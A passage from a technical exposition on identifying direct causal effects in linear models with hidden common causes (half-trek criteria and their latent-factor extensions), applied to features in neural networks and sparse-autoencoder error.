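Here L contains the hidden variables, and the entry γ_hv of Γ is the effect, or loading, of hidden variable h on feature v. The hidden variables and the noise terms e are all independent of one another, and nothing in the model causes a hidden variable. The corresponding graph, with arrows from hidden nodes to features, is a latent-factor graph. The scale of a hidden variable is arbitrary, so Barber and colleagues set its variance to 1. The error covariance matrix is then

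Ω = D + ΓᵀΓ,

where D is the diagonal matrix of noise variances.

The half-trek criterion of 2012 gets its equations from zeros in Ω. A hidden variable that affects every feature leaves no zeros, but it does leave a pattern. With one hidden variable, the error covariance of features a and c is γ_a γ_c, so any four different features satisfy

ω_ac ω_bd − ω_ad ω_bc = 0.

In other words, the block of Ω with rows a and b and columns c and d has rank one. With k hidden variables, any block that avoids the diagonal of Ω has rank at most k. If such a block is square and has more than k rows, its determinant is zero, which gives an equation in the entries of Ω even if none of them is zero.

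### Four features and one hidden cause

Suppose four features each load 1 on a hidden cause L and have noise of variance 1, and feature 3 affects feature 4 with coefficient 0.5:

X₁ = L + e₁
X₂ = L + e₂
X₃ = L + e₃
X₄ = 0.5 X₃ + L + e₄

Their covariances are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

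Regressing feature 4 on feature 3 gives 2/2 = 1.0, twice the true effect. Controlling for features 1 and 2 lowers the coefficient to 0.75 because they carry some information about L, but their own noise prevents them from removing the bias entirely. With n controls of this kind, the coefficient is 0.5 + 1/(n + 2), so 98 controls would lower it to 0.51.

After projection, the effect looks impossible to identify. The projected graph has six bidirected edges and one directed edge, which is one more than the limit of six edges in total. Let ℓ be a guess at the effect of feature 3 on feature 4. The error of feature 4 is then X₄ − ℓX₃, and its covariances with the other three errors are 1.5 − ℓ, 1.5 − ℓ and 2 − 2ℓ. Under the projected graph, these covariances can take any values, so every guess fits.

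A single hidden cause does not allow this. It requires the following block of error covariances to have determinant zero:

| | ε₁ | ε₄ |
|---|---|---|
| ε₂ | 1 | 1.5 − ℓ |
| ε₃ | 1 | 2 − 2ℓ |

The determinant is 0.5 − ℓ, so the effect must be 0.5. Equivalently, the second column is some multiple ψ of the first. Writing λ for the effect, this gives two linear equations:

1.5 = λ + ψ
2 = 2λ + ψ

The solution is λ = 0.5 and ψ = 1. The extra unknown ψ is the loading of feature 4 divided by the loading of feature 1, and it serves to cancel the hidden cause:

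X₄ − 0.5 X₃ − X₁ = e₄ − e₁.

Features 2 and 3 contain neither e₁ nor e₄, so both are uncorrelated with this difference, and each zero covariance gives one of the two equations. Feature 1 is a noisy measurement of L, but its noise doesn't affect either covariance because features 2 and 3 don't share it.

For other loadings and noise variances, the solution is

λ = (σ₁₂σ₃₄ − σ₁₃σ₂₄) / (σ₁₂σ₃₃ − σ₁₃σ₂₃).

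The denominator equals γ₁γ₂ times the noise variance of feature 3. It is nonzero only if features 1 and 2 both respond to the hidden cause and feature 3 varies in ways the hidden cause does not explain. If features 1 and 2 had loadings of 0.1, the denominator would be 0.01 instead of 1, and the estimate would be far more sensitive to sampling error.

Four features have ten distinct covariances and this model has nine parameters, which leaves one equation as a test: σ₁₃σ₂₄ = σ₁₄σ₂₃. The test would detect a second hidden cause shared by features 2 and 4, but not one shared by features 3 and 4. If that cause raised their error covariance by 0.3 without changing the error variances, the second equation would become 2.3 = 2λ + ψ and the estimate would be 0.8. The method therefore depends on outside reasons to believe that features 3 and 4 share no hidden cause except L.

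### The latent-factor half-trek criterion

Barber and colleagues turn this calculation into a graphical test, the latent-factor half-trek criterion (LF-HTC). A latent-factor half-trek from y to p is either a directed path through features, or a step y ← h → x through a hidden variable h followed by such a path from x to p. The hidden variable counts as part of both the left and the right side, so two half-treks without a sided intersection cannot use the same hidden variable.

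The test for a feature v, with measured parents pa(v), looks for three sets: witnesses Y, auxiliary features Z, and hidden variables H to cancel. They satisfy the LF-HTC with respect to v if

1. Z and H have the same size, Y has as many members as pa(v) and H together, and Z contains no parent of v,
2. Y contains neither v nor any member of Z, and H contains every hidden variable that affects both a member of Y and a member of Z ∪ {v}, and
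3. some system of latent-factor half-treks from Y to Z ∪ pa(v) has no sided intersection, and each half-trek in it that ends at a z in Z has the form y ← h → z with h in H.

By their theorem, all effects into v are then rationally identifiable if the effects into two sets of features already are. The first set is Z, and the second contains every witness that a half-trek avoiding H can reach from Z ∪ {v}. In the four-feature example, v is feature 4, Z = {1}, H = {L} and Y = {2, 3}. The half-treks are feature 3 by itself and 2 ← L → 1.

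The linear system follows from the rank of one block of Ω, with rows Y and columns Z ∪ {v}. Condition 2 ensures that the block contains no noise variances and no contributions from hidden variables outside H. Its rank is therefore at most the size of H, but it has one more column than that, so the columns are linearly dependent. Condition 3 makes the columns for Z independent for almost all parameters. The column for v must then be a combination of them:

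Ω_Y,v = Ω_Y,Z ψ.

The weights ψ are the ones that cancel every hidden variable in H from the difference ε_v − Σ_z ψ_z ε_z. Replacing ε_v by X_v minus the contributions of its parents gives one equation for each witness y:

Σ_p Cov(R_y, X_p) λ_pv + Σ_z Cov(R_y, ε_z) ψ_z = Cov(R_y, X_v).

R_y is the residual ε_y if a half-trek avoiding H leads from Z ∪ {v} to y, and the raw variable X_y if none does. The effects into witnesses and auxiliary features must be known first because they are needed to compute those features' residuals. The system has as many equations as unknowns, and condition 3 makes it invertible for almost all parameters. When Z and H are empty, it reduces to the system of the original half-trek criterion.

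To illustrate the recursion, suppose we add an arrow from feature 2 to feature 3 with coefficient 0.5 and leave the rest of the example unchanged. The equations for feature 4 become 2 = 2λ₃₄ + ψ and 3.25 = 3.5λ₃₄ + 1.5ψ, which again give λ₃₄ = 0.5. For feature 3, the auxiliary feature is again 1, and the witnesses are 2 and 4. Because feature 4 is downstream of feature 3, we replace it with its residual, X₄ − 0.5X₃. The equations are then 2 = 2λ₂₃ + ψ and 1.5 = λ₂₃ + ψ, which give λ₂₃ = 0.5.

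If the effect of feature 2 on feature 3 is 1 instead of 0.5, the method fails because the two equations for feature 4, 2.5 = 3λ₃₄ + ψ and 5 = 6λ₃₄ + 2ψ, are equivalent. No other method could do better with these covariances, because setting λ₂₃ to 2/3 and λ₃₄ to zero, with suitable loadings and noise variances, also reproduces them exactly. The failure comes from an exact balance among loadings, noise variances and an effect that all equal 1, rather than from a zero coefficient as in the earlier instrument example. Parameters drawn at random would almost never produce such a balance, but a constraint that ties parameters together might.

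The sets Y, Z and {v} do not overlap, so applying the criterion to a feature with p parents requires at least p + 2|H| + 1 measured features. If ten hidden variables affect all of 100 features, H must contain all ten, and the criterion can handle a feature with at most 79 parents. Barber and colleagues prove that H never needs to include hidden variables that affect three features or fewer. A two-by-two block that avoids the diagonal involves four features, so a hidden variable with fewer than four children cannot provide the rank condition.

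Once Z and H are fixed, a maximum-flow computation determines whether suitable witnesses exist. Searching over all choices of Z and H takes polynomial time if the size of H is bounded, but the problem is NP-complete without a bound. Barber and colleagues implement the method in the R package SEMID.

### Errors that projection causes

Counting dimensions shows how much projection can discard. When one hidden variable affects all d features, d loadings and d noise variances determine Ω. Subtracting these 2d parameters from the d(d + 1)/2 covariances gives a limit of d(d − 3)/2 directed edges. For 100 features, the limit is 4,850, whereas the projected graph allows none. Staying within the limit does not guarantee identifiability, and the limit falls as hidden causes are added. With ten hidden variables that each affect all 100 features, it is 3,995, and with 87 it is zero. How useful these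 theorems are for neural networks therefore depends on whether a few hidden causes account for most of the confounding.

Barber and colleagues give the example of a medical trial in which patients receive two randomised doses in sequence and doctors record three outcomes. A hidden patient characteristic affects all three outcomes, and the trial includes one noisy measurement of it. The LF-HTC identifies the effects of the first dose and the first outcome on the second outcome. Barber and colleagues verified that no method could identify these two effects from the projected graph.

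Projection can also make an unidentifiable effect look identifiable. This error is more dangerous because it gives the researcher a formula that does not work. One example has five features, y, z, p, q and v, where p and q affect v with coefficients 0.5 and 0.2. A hidden variable L affects y, z, p and q, each with loading 1. A second hidden variable affects p and v, and a third affects q and v.

The projected graph passes the original half-trek criterion. The witnesses for v are y and z, and the half-treks y ↔ p and z ↔ q share no node. The system for the two effects has this matrix:

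| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| y | ω_yp | ω_yq |
| z | ω_zp | ω_zq |

All four error covariances come from L and equal 1, so both equations reduce to λ_pv + λ_qv = 0.7. Other loadings would change the weights in this sum but would still leave only one equation for two effects. If the four covariances could vary freely, the matrix would be invertible for almost all values. The LF-HTC avoids the mistake of treating them as free because both half-treks would have to pass through L.

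"Almost all" therefore means different things for the two graphs. The projected graph allows a 13-dimensional set of error covariance matrices. The three hidden variables can produce only an 11-dimensional subset of these, all of which lies inside the projected graph's exceptional set. Barber and colleagues also report dimensions of 13 and 11 for their own example of this error. In a finite sample, the estimated matrix would almost never be exactly singular, so software would return a number for each effect, and very large standard errors might be the only warning.

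### Auxiliary features with unidentified parents

The LF-HTC often fails on graphs with many directed edges because it needs auxiliary features that are not parents of v and whose incoming effects are already known. *Identifying Direct Causal Effects in Latent Factor Models*, from May 2026, relaxes both requirements in an extension called the eLF-HTC.

Suppose an auxiliary feature z has a parent w whose effect on z is unknown. The difference that cancels the hidden cause is then

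X_v − λ_pv X_p − ψX_z + ψλ_wz X_w.

It contains a product of two unknowns as the coefficient on X_w. Treating this product as a single new unknown keeps the equations linear but requires one more witness.

The paper's example is a chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 with an extra arrow 1 → 5 and one hidden cause. The LF-HTC cannot certify this graph. The eLF-HTC starts with the effect of 3 on 4 and uses feature 6 as the auxiliary feature, although the effect of 5 on 6 is still unknown. The witnesses 1, 2 and 3 give three equations:

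σ_y3 λ₃₄ + σ_y6 ψ + σ_y5 φ = σ_y4, for y = 1, 2, 3.

The third unknown, φ, equals −ψλ₅₆, so the solution gives λ₃₄ directly and λ₅₆ as −φ/ψ. The remaining effects can then be computed recursively.

The eLF-HTC also allows a parent of v to serve as the auxiliary feature. Return to the first four-feature example, without the arrow from 2 to 3, and let feature 1 affect feature 4 with coefficient 0.3. The equations from witnesses 2 and 3 are now

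1.8 = λ₃₄ + ψ′
2.3 = 2λ₃₄ + ψ′

and the solution is λ₃₄ = 0.5 and ψ′ = 1.3. The new unknown ψ′ is the sum of the loading ratio, 1, and the direct effect of feature 1, 0.3. These equations cannot separate the two, but the effect of feature 3 does not depend on separating them. Using feature 3 as the auxiliary feature and features 1 and 2 as witnesses gives 2.1 = 2λ₁₄ + ψ″ and 1.8 = λ₁₄ + ψ″, so λ₁₄ = 0.3. Under the LF-HTC, a feature with two parents and one hidden cause to cancel would need at least five measured features.

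The same kind of shortage occurs in the paper's example about household energy use. Household size, appliances and heated floor area all affect total consumption, and socio-economic status is a hidden cause of all four. A fifth measured variable, such as the value of the household's car, also depends on socio-economic status. Because total consumption has three parents and one hidden cause, the LF-HTC would need six measured variables to identify the parents' effects on it, while the new method identifies them with five.

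In the general definition, W_v is the set of parents of v whose effects are treated as unknown, W_z is the corresponding set for each auxiliary feature z, and W_Z is the union of the sets W_z. Z and H again have the same size. Y must have as many members as W_v ∪ Z ∪ W_Z, and the half-treks must reach every member of that union. The condition on shared hidden variables stays the same. An auxiliary feature can belong to W_v or W_Z only if the effects of all its parents are treated as unknown. The theorem then identifies the effects on v of those members of W_v whose coefficients have not merged with another unknown. The effects into the witnesses that need residuals must still be known.

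The full algorithm combines this criterion with determinant formulas and a procedure that deletes identified edges and tries again on the smaller graph. In exhaustive tests on small graphs, it certifies far more than the LF-HTC does. The algorithm's worst-case running time is more than exponential, but restricting the search makes it polynomial.

### Hidden variables that cause one another

The LF-HTC and its extension assume that hidden variables are independent and have no causes in the graph. An unmeasured feature in the middle of a neural network violates this assumption if earlier features affect it. Sturma and Drton's latent-subgraph criterion removes the assumption by allowing arrows between hidden variables and from measured features to hidden ones. It identifies semi-direct effects, so it cannot distinguish a direct effect of 0.5 from a direct effect of 0.2 plus an effect of 0.3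 through an unmeasured feature.

The latent subgraph is the full graph without the arrows that leave measured features. It implies a covariance matrix for the features, which is the error covariance matrix Ω. The formula for Σ keeps its usual form, with semi-direct effects Λ̄ in place of Λ. Treks in this subgraph can pass through several hidden variables, so the criterion uses two sets of hidden variables, H₁ and H₂. Each trek from a witness to a member of Z ∪ {v} must contain a node of H₁ on the side that leads to the witness, or a node of H₂ on the other side. The corresponding block of Ω then has rank at most |H₁| + |H₂|.

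The remaining conditions resemble those of the LF-HTC. Z has |H₁| + |H₂| members, none of which has a semi-direct effect on v. Y has one member for each semi-direct effect into v and one for each member of Z, and it contains neither v nor any member of Z. A system of treks without a sided intersection must connect Y to the semi-direct parents of v and to Z. The left side of each trek must stay in the latent subgraph, and so must the right side of each trek that ends in Z. The effects then solve a linear system like the earlier one, and some other effects must again be known first. Sturma and Drton note that their criterion covers every case the LF-HTC covers, as well as others.

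The advantage shows when several hidden variables act through a bottleneck. Let U₁ and U₂ be independent hidden variables of variance 1, and let them jointly cause a third hidden variable, B:

B = U₁ + U₂ + e_B
X₁ = B + e₁
X₂ = U₁ + e₂
X₃ = U₁ + U₂ + e₃
X₄ = 0.5 X₃ + B + e₄

All noise terms have variance 1. Every trek in the latent subgraph from features 2 and 3 to features 1 and 4 passes through B on its way to 1 or 4, so H₂ = {B} and H₁ is empty. The witnesses 2 and 3 give the equations 1.5 = λ + ψ and 3.5 = 3λ + 2ψ, so λ = 0.5 and ψ = 1.

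Before this work, the usual approach was to redraw the graph with every hidden variable as an independent source. In this example, U₁, U₂ and the noise in B would become three separate causes with arrows straight to the features. The error covariance matrix could then vary in all ten of its dimensions. With the effect of feature 3 on feature 4, there would be eleven unknowns for ten covariances, so the effect would no longer be identifiable.

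Redrawing can also cause the opposite error. In an example from the discussion of the half-trek criterion, witnesses y and z reached the parents p and q only through a shared feature w, which made their two equations proportional. The criterion detects this when w is measured. But if w is hidden, the redrawn graph has four separate arrows from y and z to p and q, so the half-treks y → p and z → q seem to supply two independent equations even though the true equations are still proportional. Sturma and Drton tested 7,000 random graphs and found that their criterion certified 141 of them only in the original form and five only in the redrawn form.

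Identifying semi-direct effects can also be a first step towards identifying effects between hidden variables. Once Λ̄ is known, so is Ω, which depends only on the latent subgraph. In Sturma and Drton's air-pollution study, both air pollution and inflammation are hidden, and each has several measured indicators. Sturma and Drton remove the semi-direct effects between measured variables and fix the scales of the hidden variables. They can then recover the size of air pollution's effect on inflammation, but not its sign, from four entries of Ω.

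Checking the latent-subgraph criterion requires solving a series of integer linear programs, and the general problem is NP-hard. The criterion also needs auxiliary features whose incoming effects are known, a requirement that the eLF-HTC relaxes. However, the eLF-HTC still assumes that hidden variables are independent sources. *Identifying Direct Causal Effects in Latent Factor Models* leaves combining the two approaches to future work.

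## How many small graphs are identifiable: exhaustive counts

A graph that fails a half-trek test may still be identifiable, so the tests' value depends on how many identifiable graphs they miss. For small graphs, computer algebra can determine this. The covariance formula gives one polynomial equation per covariance. A coefficient λ can be written as b/a, where a and b depend only on the covariances, exactly when these equations imply aλ = b. A Gröbner basis, which does for polynomial equations roughly what Gaussian elimination does for linear ones, shows whether such an equation exists. Running this computation on every graph of a given size shows which ones are identifiable, and the half-trek tests can be checked against those results.

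### Mixed graphs with up to five nodes

Foygel and colleagues classified every mixed graph with three to five nodes, treating graphs that differ only in the names of the nodes as one. The five-node graphs within the edge limit, which is ten for five nodes, divide as follows, where "HTC" gives the number that the half-trek criterion or its companion theorem classifies:

| Solutions for typical covariances | Acyclic | HTC | With cycles | HTC |
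|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (rationally identifiable) | 32,378 | 32,257 | 91,040 | 78,586 |
| Several, but finitely many | 1,166 | – | 44,703 | – |
| Infinitely many | 70,126 | 70,099 | 212,432 | 202,697 |

Therefore, 99.6 per cent of the identifiable acyclic graphs and 86 per cent of the identifiable graphs with cycles pass the criterion. Of the 715 acyclic graphs with four nodes within the edge limit, 343 are identifiable, and all 343 pass. Hollering and colleagues recomputed that count in 2026 and also got 343.

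Most mixed graphs are not identifiable by any method. Another 152,520 acyclic five-node graphs exceed the edge limit, and including them brings the identifiable share down to 13 per cent. For graphs with cycles, the identifiable share is 1 per cent.

Tian's decomposition recovers nine of the 121 identifiable acyclic graphs that the half-trek criterion misses. In the other 112, bidirected edges connect all five nodes, so the decomposition cannot split the graph. The older G-criterion shows that 31,830 acyclic graphs are identifiable, 427 fewer than the half-trek criterion.

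The middle row of the table counts complex solutions as well as real ones, and the number of real solutions can depend on the coefficients. In one five-node example from Foygel and colleagues, with the other parameters fixed at particular values, only one real solution fits the covariances when the effect of node 1 on node 2 is between about −2.16 and 3.44, while three fit outside that range.

Foygel and colleagues did not know which larger graphs were identifiable, so they ran only the half-trek tests on them. They drew 5,000 random graphs for each of ten edge counts, from one to ten edges per node, first with 25 nodes and then with 50. The tests showed that most of the acyclic graphs were identifiable and left extremely few undecided. When cycles were allowed, the undecided share grew rapidly with the number of edges.

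The bidirected edges in these random graphs are scattered across the nodes, so the graphs are a poor model of broad confounding. An acyclic random graph with 50 nodes and 500 edges has about 250 bidirected edges on average. A single hidden cause of 23 features would produce 253, one for each pair of those features.

### Six features with shared hidden causes

*Identifying Direct Causal Effects in Latent Factor Models* reports counts for graphs that keep the hidden causes as nodes. In its first setting, one hidden cause affects all six features, and the direct effects among the features can form any acyclic graph with at most nine arrows, the most that the dimension count permits. The last column of the table below is for the combined method, which adds determinant formulas and edge deletion to the eLF-HTC.

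| Direct effects | Graphs | Identifiable | LF-HTC | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 70 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| 5 | 163 | 159 | 134 | 159 |
| 6 | 407 | 398 | 250 | 398 |
| 7 | 796 | 747 | 234 | 743 |
| 8 | 1,169 | 956 | 64 | 938 |
| 9 | 1,291 | 631 | 4 | 606 |
| Total | 3,896 | 2,961 | 755 | 2,914 |

Overall, the LF-HTC certifies 25 per cent of the identifiable graphs and the combined method certifies 98 per cent. Each of the combined method's three parts certifies graphs that the other two miss. The paper leaves formulas for the remaining 47 graphs to future work. The algebraic check used for the "Identifiable" column decides identifiability "with reasonable accuracy", in the paper's words, but does not produce formulas.

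The LF-HTC's decline is partly due to the small number of features. With one hidden cause to cancel, it can handle at most three parents per target when there are six features, but up to 97 when there are 100.

The second setting allows at most six direct effects and has two hidden causes, one affecting features 1 to 4 and the other features 4 to 6. Of the 31,045 graphs, 14,336 (46 per cent) are identifiable, compared with 76 per cent in the first setting. The LF-HTC certifies 10,193 of the identifiable graphs, and the combined method certifies 14,000. In earlier counts for the same graphs, the original half-trek criterion, applied after projection, certified 2,574.

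The graphs with a single direct effect show why more graphs fail here. Six of the eight, counted up to renaming, are identifiable. An effect of feature 4 on feature 5 is identifiable because feature 1 can serve as an instrument. Feature 1 covaries with feature 4 through the first hidden cause and shares no hidden cause with feature 5. An effect of feature 5 on feature 6 has no such instrument, so the three covariances among features 4, 5 and 6 would have to determine four unknowns, the three loadings and the effect. The other failure, an effect of feature 5 on feature 4, has the same cause.

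### What the methods cost to run

The exhaustive counts stop at five or six features because computing Gröbner bases takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Dörfler and colleagues cite running times from seconds to 75 days for graphs with four nodes. On a recent laptop, Hollering and colleagues needed at most about 20 seconds for any identifiable four-node graph, but the same standard method did not finish in a reasonable time on many five-node graphs. Foygel and colleagues completed the five-node graphs by first greatly shrinking the system of equations.

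Checking the half-trek criterion takes time of order m⁵ for m features, and its companion test takes time of order m⁶. For 1,000 features, m⁵ is 10¹⁵, which is within reach of a computing cluster. For a transcoder with 30 million features, m⁵ is about 2 × 10³⁷, so nobody could check the criterion on the whole dictionary without exploiting some special structure.

The LF-HTC runs in polynomial time only if the number of hidden causes to cancel is limited, and it can be slow even for 100 features. If ten hidden causes affect all of them, the algorithm needs ten auxiliary features for each target, and there are about 16 trillion ways to choose them from the other 99. Each choice requires a separate maximum-flow computation, although the search can stop at the first success. With one hidden cause, there are at most 99 choices. In the combined method, the determinant formulas account for much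 of the running time. *Identifying Direct Causal Effects in Latent Factor Models* recommends trying the full version first and simplifying it if it does not finish.

Hollering and colleagues speed up symbolic algebra for acyclic mixed graphs. They give each covariance a weight equal to the length of the longest trek between its two variables. With one extra variable, all terms in an equation then have the same total weight, so the computation can derive simple consequences before complicated ones. It stops at the first formula that identifies a coefficient, treats that coefficient as known, and starts again. For a fixed degree, the running time is quasi-polynomial, with an exponent that grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

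The algorithm was tested on 1,000 random ten-node graphs, with formulas up to degree 5 and a limit of ten seconds per graph. It certified 697 graphs as identifiable, while the standard method certified 132. Among the 347 graphs with 20 or more edges, the algorithm certified 229 and the standard method certified none. The proven bound on running time exceeds 10²⁰⁰⁰ operations for ten nodes and degree 5, so it is a poor guide to the actual times. The graphs that the algorithm did not certify may be unidentifiable, or they may need a higher degree or more time.

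*Identification for Tree-Shaped Structural Causal Models in Polynomial Time* (Gupta and Bläser, 2023) gives a fast, complete randomised algorithm for graphs whose directed edges form a tree, with any pattern of bidirected edges. For each coefficient, the algorithm decides whether typical covariances determine it uniquely, narrow it to two values or leave it unidentifiable, and the paper proves that these are the only cases. But a tree allows each feature only one measured parent. For general graphs, Dörfler and colleagues conjecture that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, or as hard as the complementary problem.

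### Equal weights and small graphs

An exhaustive count gives every graph the same weight, and there are far more dense graphs than sparse ones. The LF-HTC certifies 69 of the 70 identifiable six-feature graphs with one hidden cause and at most four direct effects, but only 68 of the 1,587 with eight or nine direct effects. Its overall rate of 25 per cent is therefore low mostly because there are so many dense graphs. Estimating its success rate for network features would require weighting each graph by how often it occurs among such features, and no published study appears to report those frequencies.

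A graph also counts as a failure if even one of its effects is unidentified. In the household-energy example from the previous section, the LF-HTC identifies two of the five direct effects, those of household size on appliances and on floor area. That graph would be counted as a failure in the tables, even though a researcher might need only those two effects.

Extrapolating these rates from six features to thousands would be a guess, because it is unclear whether they rise or fall as graphs grow. Measuring more features provides more candidate witnesses, which helps identification. But a larger set of features may also depend on more hidden causes, and the six-feature experiments include at most two.

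### Small denominators

All of these counts assume exact covariances, but with a finite sample an identification formula can magnify the sampling error. Take a formula λ = b/a, and let δ_a and δ_b be the errors in the estimates of a and b. The error in the estimated effect is then exactly

(δ_b − λδ_a) / (a + δ_a).

As a shrinks, the errors in the numerator stay about the same size, so the quotient grows.

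Small denominators need not be rare. Suppose an instrument with variance 1 reaches the cause of interest along a chain of k arrows and covaries with it in no other way. The denominator is then the product of the k coefficients. If these are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the product is zero with probability zero, but it is often small:

| Arrows from instrument to cause | Probability that the denominator is below 0.01 in size |
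|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 5 | 51% |

If the cause also has a variance near 1, the standard error of the denominator is about 0.01 with 10,000 independent samples, as in the earlier instrument example. At five arrows, the denominator would be smaller than this about half the time, making the formula close to useless even though the graph passes the half-trek criterion. A million samples would reduce the standard error to about 0.001, but the denominator would still be smaller than that in 18 per cent of cases. The uniform distribution is only an illustration, but any chain of moderately weak effects has the same problem.

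*Stability of Linear Structural Equation Models of Causal Inference* (2019) defines a stricter property than generic identifiability. A model is robustly identifiable at given parameter values if a small change in the covariances changes the recovered parameters only slightly. An efficient recovery algorithm does not guarantee this for most parameter values, because badly conditioned covariance matrices may not be rare.

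The most favourable result is for bow-free graphs, in which no feature shares a hidden cause with a feature it directly affects. Sankararaman, Louis and Goyal (2020), in *Robust Identifiability in Linear Structural Equation Models of Causal Inference*, give a condition on the parameters that ensures robust identifiability in these graphs, and prove that it holds with high probability when the parameters are random. Under this condition, existing algorithms are already robust. However, a hidden cause that affects every feature confounds every direct effect, so the result does not cover the six-feature graphs above with one or more arrows. For those graphs, *Identifying Direct Causal Effects in Latent Factor Models* leaves to future work how its formulas behave in finite samples and how to choose between several valid formulas for the same effect.

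## What the construction of a network implies for identification

The exhaustive counts include every possible graph, but a neural network's architecture permits only some of them. Suppose for now that the network is linear. Layer order helps identification because it rules out backward effects. Dense connections between layers and residual connections, which let early features bypass later ones, make identification harder. The largest obstacle is that all features depend on the same input.

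### Layer order and residual connections

A forward pass computes one layer after another, so no feature can affect an earlier layer. Neurons in the same layer don't affect one another either, because the network computes them in parallel. The same is true of the latents in most SAEs, but in a TopK SAE, which sets all but the k largest latents to zero, a rise in one latent can switch off another.

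Attention moves information between token positions, but only from earlier layers to later ones, so the order still holds when a model processes a fixed text. If the model generates the text, a late-layer feature can influence the next token, which then influences early-layer features at the next position. Pooling each feature's values over all positions then creates a cycle, so covariances for these methods should come from fixed text.

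With three features in one layer and three in a later one, layer order rules out 21 of the 30 possible arrows. The remaining graph is acyclic, which would be enough to identify the direct effects from covariances if no feature shared a hidden cause with a feature it affects. But the topic or language of a text can influence features in every layer, so that condition is unlikely to hold in a language model.

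To serve as an instrument, an early feature would have to affect the target only through the cause of interest. In a network without residual connections, an effect of layer 1 on layer 3 must pass through layer 2, but it can pass through any feature there, not just the cause of interest. Residual connections add paths that skip layer 2, because anything an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

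Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, studied how a small model trained on Python code closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The model's first multilayer perceptron writes two signals to the residual stream, one that detects quotation marks and one that distinguishes single from double. An attention head in layer 10 reads both directly. If a researcher used either signal as an instrument for the effect of a layer-5 feature on that head, the direct path would bias the estimate.

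Measuring the entire residual stream at a middle layer, at every token position, would block such paths, because the stream is the only input to later layers. Measuring only some latents from that layer does not block them, because the rest of the stream still carries the early signal. That signal therefore has a semi-direct effect on the later feature.

### What the error terms contain

When dropout and other random training methods are off, the input fully determines a network's activations. The error term in a feature's equation therefore contains only what the researcher did not measure, all of which depends on the same input. The half-trek theorems require two features' error terms to be uncorrelated wherever the graph shows no hidden common cause, but nothing in the architecture ensures that they are.

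If a researcher measures every input to a linear layer, there is no error term at all. The outputs are Y = WᵀX, where W contains the weights, and regression gives

Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_XY = W,

provided that Σ_XX is invertible. Sampling error doesn't matter here, because any sample with an invertible covariance matrix gives the weights exactly, apart from rounding. The inputs can be correlated for any reason, including a common dependence on the topic.

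Confounding arises when the researcher measures only some of the inputs. Let Y = 2X₁ + 3X₂, where both inputs have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.4. Regressing Y on both inputs gives the coefficients 2 and 3. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives 2 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.2, because the error term is now 3X₂, which is correlated with X₁.

Other token positions cause the same problem. In another circuit that Gao and colleagues traced, an attention head averages an open-bracket detector over the context to measure how deeply a list is nested. Suppose the context has 100 tokens, and the detector has variance 1 at each token and covariance 0.1 between any two. The direct effect of the current token's detector on the average is 0.01. Regressing the average on that detector alone gives 0.01 + 99 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.109, almost eleven times the direct effect.

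### SAE error as a hidden common cause

SAE latents leave part of the activation vector unexplained. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the residual stream as x = decode(a) + e, where a contains the latents and e is the reconstruction error. Later layers read the whole of x, so e affects them too. The latents and the error are both functions of x, which creates the path

latent ← x → e → later feature.

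If e is unmeasured, it can act as a hidden common cause of latents in different layers.

The error e is harmless only if the part of it that affects later features is uncorrelated with the measured latents. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that SAE error is partly predictable, using about 247,000 activations from 300 texts and SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the activation vector predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector, and between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in its squared length. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. The SAE outputs of the components feeding into a layer could explain up to about 10 per cent of that layer's SAE error, so the error does correlate with measured upstream features.

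The model's computation also depends on the error. Engels and colleagues split the error into a part that is linear in the activations and a remainder, and found that each contributed to the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuits of about 100 latents that explain most of a small model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement. These circuits also include the SAE errors as nodes, and removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupts the model. A graph of the latents alone therefore omits causes of the model's behaviour.

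The usual measure of the error, the share of variance explained, can be very misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the activation variance in the middle layers of ten language models. This direction comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions. An SAE that reproduces it well gets a high score even if it misses much of the remaining variance. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

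Some of this confounding is easy to remove. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations occur mainly at the first token, so being first in the text is a common cause of many features. Excluding that token reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same exclusion leaves the share at 99.7 per cent. A researcher could instead measure the activation along the dominant direction and include it in the graph.

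The massive activations also affect which latents an SAE learns. Many combinations of latents reconstruct the dominant direction equally well, so SAEs trained from different random seeds use different combinations. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second SAE. Because a direct effect is relative to the measured features, an effect of such a latent in one dictionary may have no counterpart in another. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 latents in the affected models recurred.

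The rest of the error probably has many dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses an idealised dictionary in which part of the activation is spread evenly over n directions. With a fixed number of active latents, the share of this part that a TopK code captures goes to zero as n grows. The theorem applies to that model rather than to real activations, but it suggests that sparse codes leave dense variation in the error. This would make the latent-factor half-trek criterion harder to satisfy, because it needs another auxiliary feature and another witness for every hidden cause it cancels.

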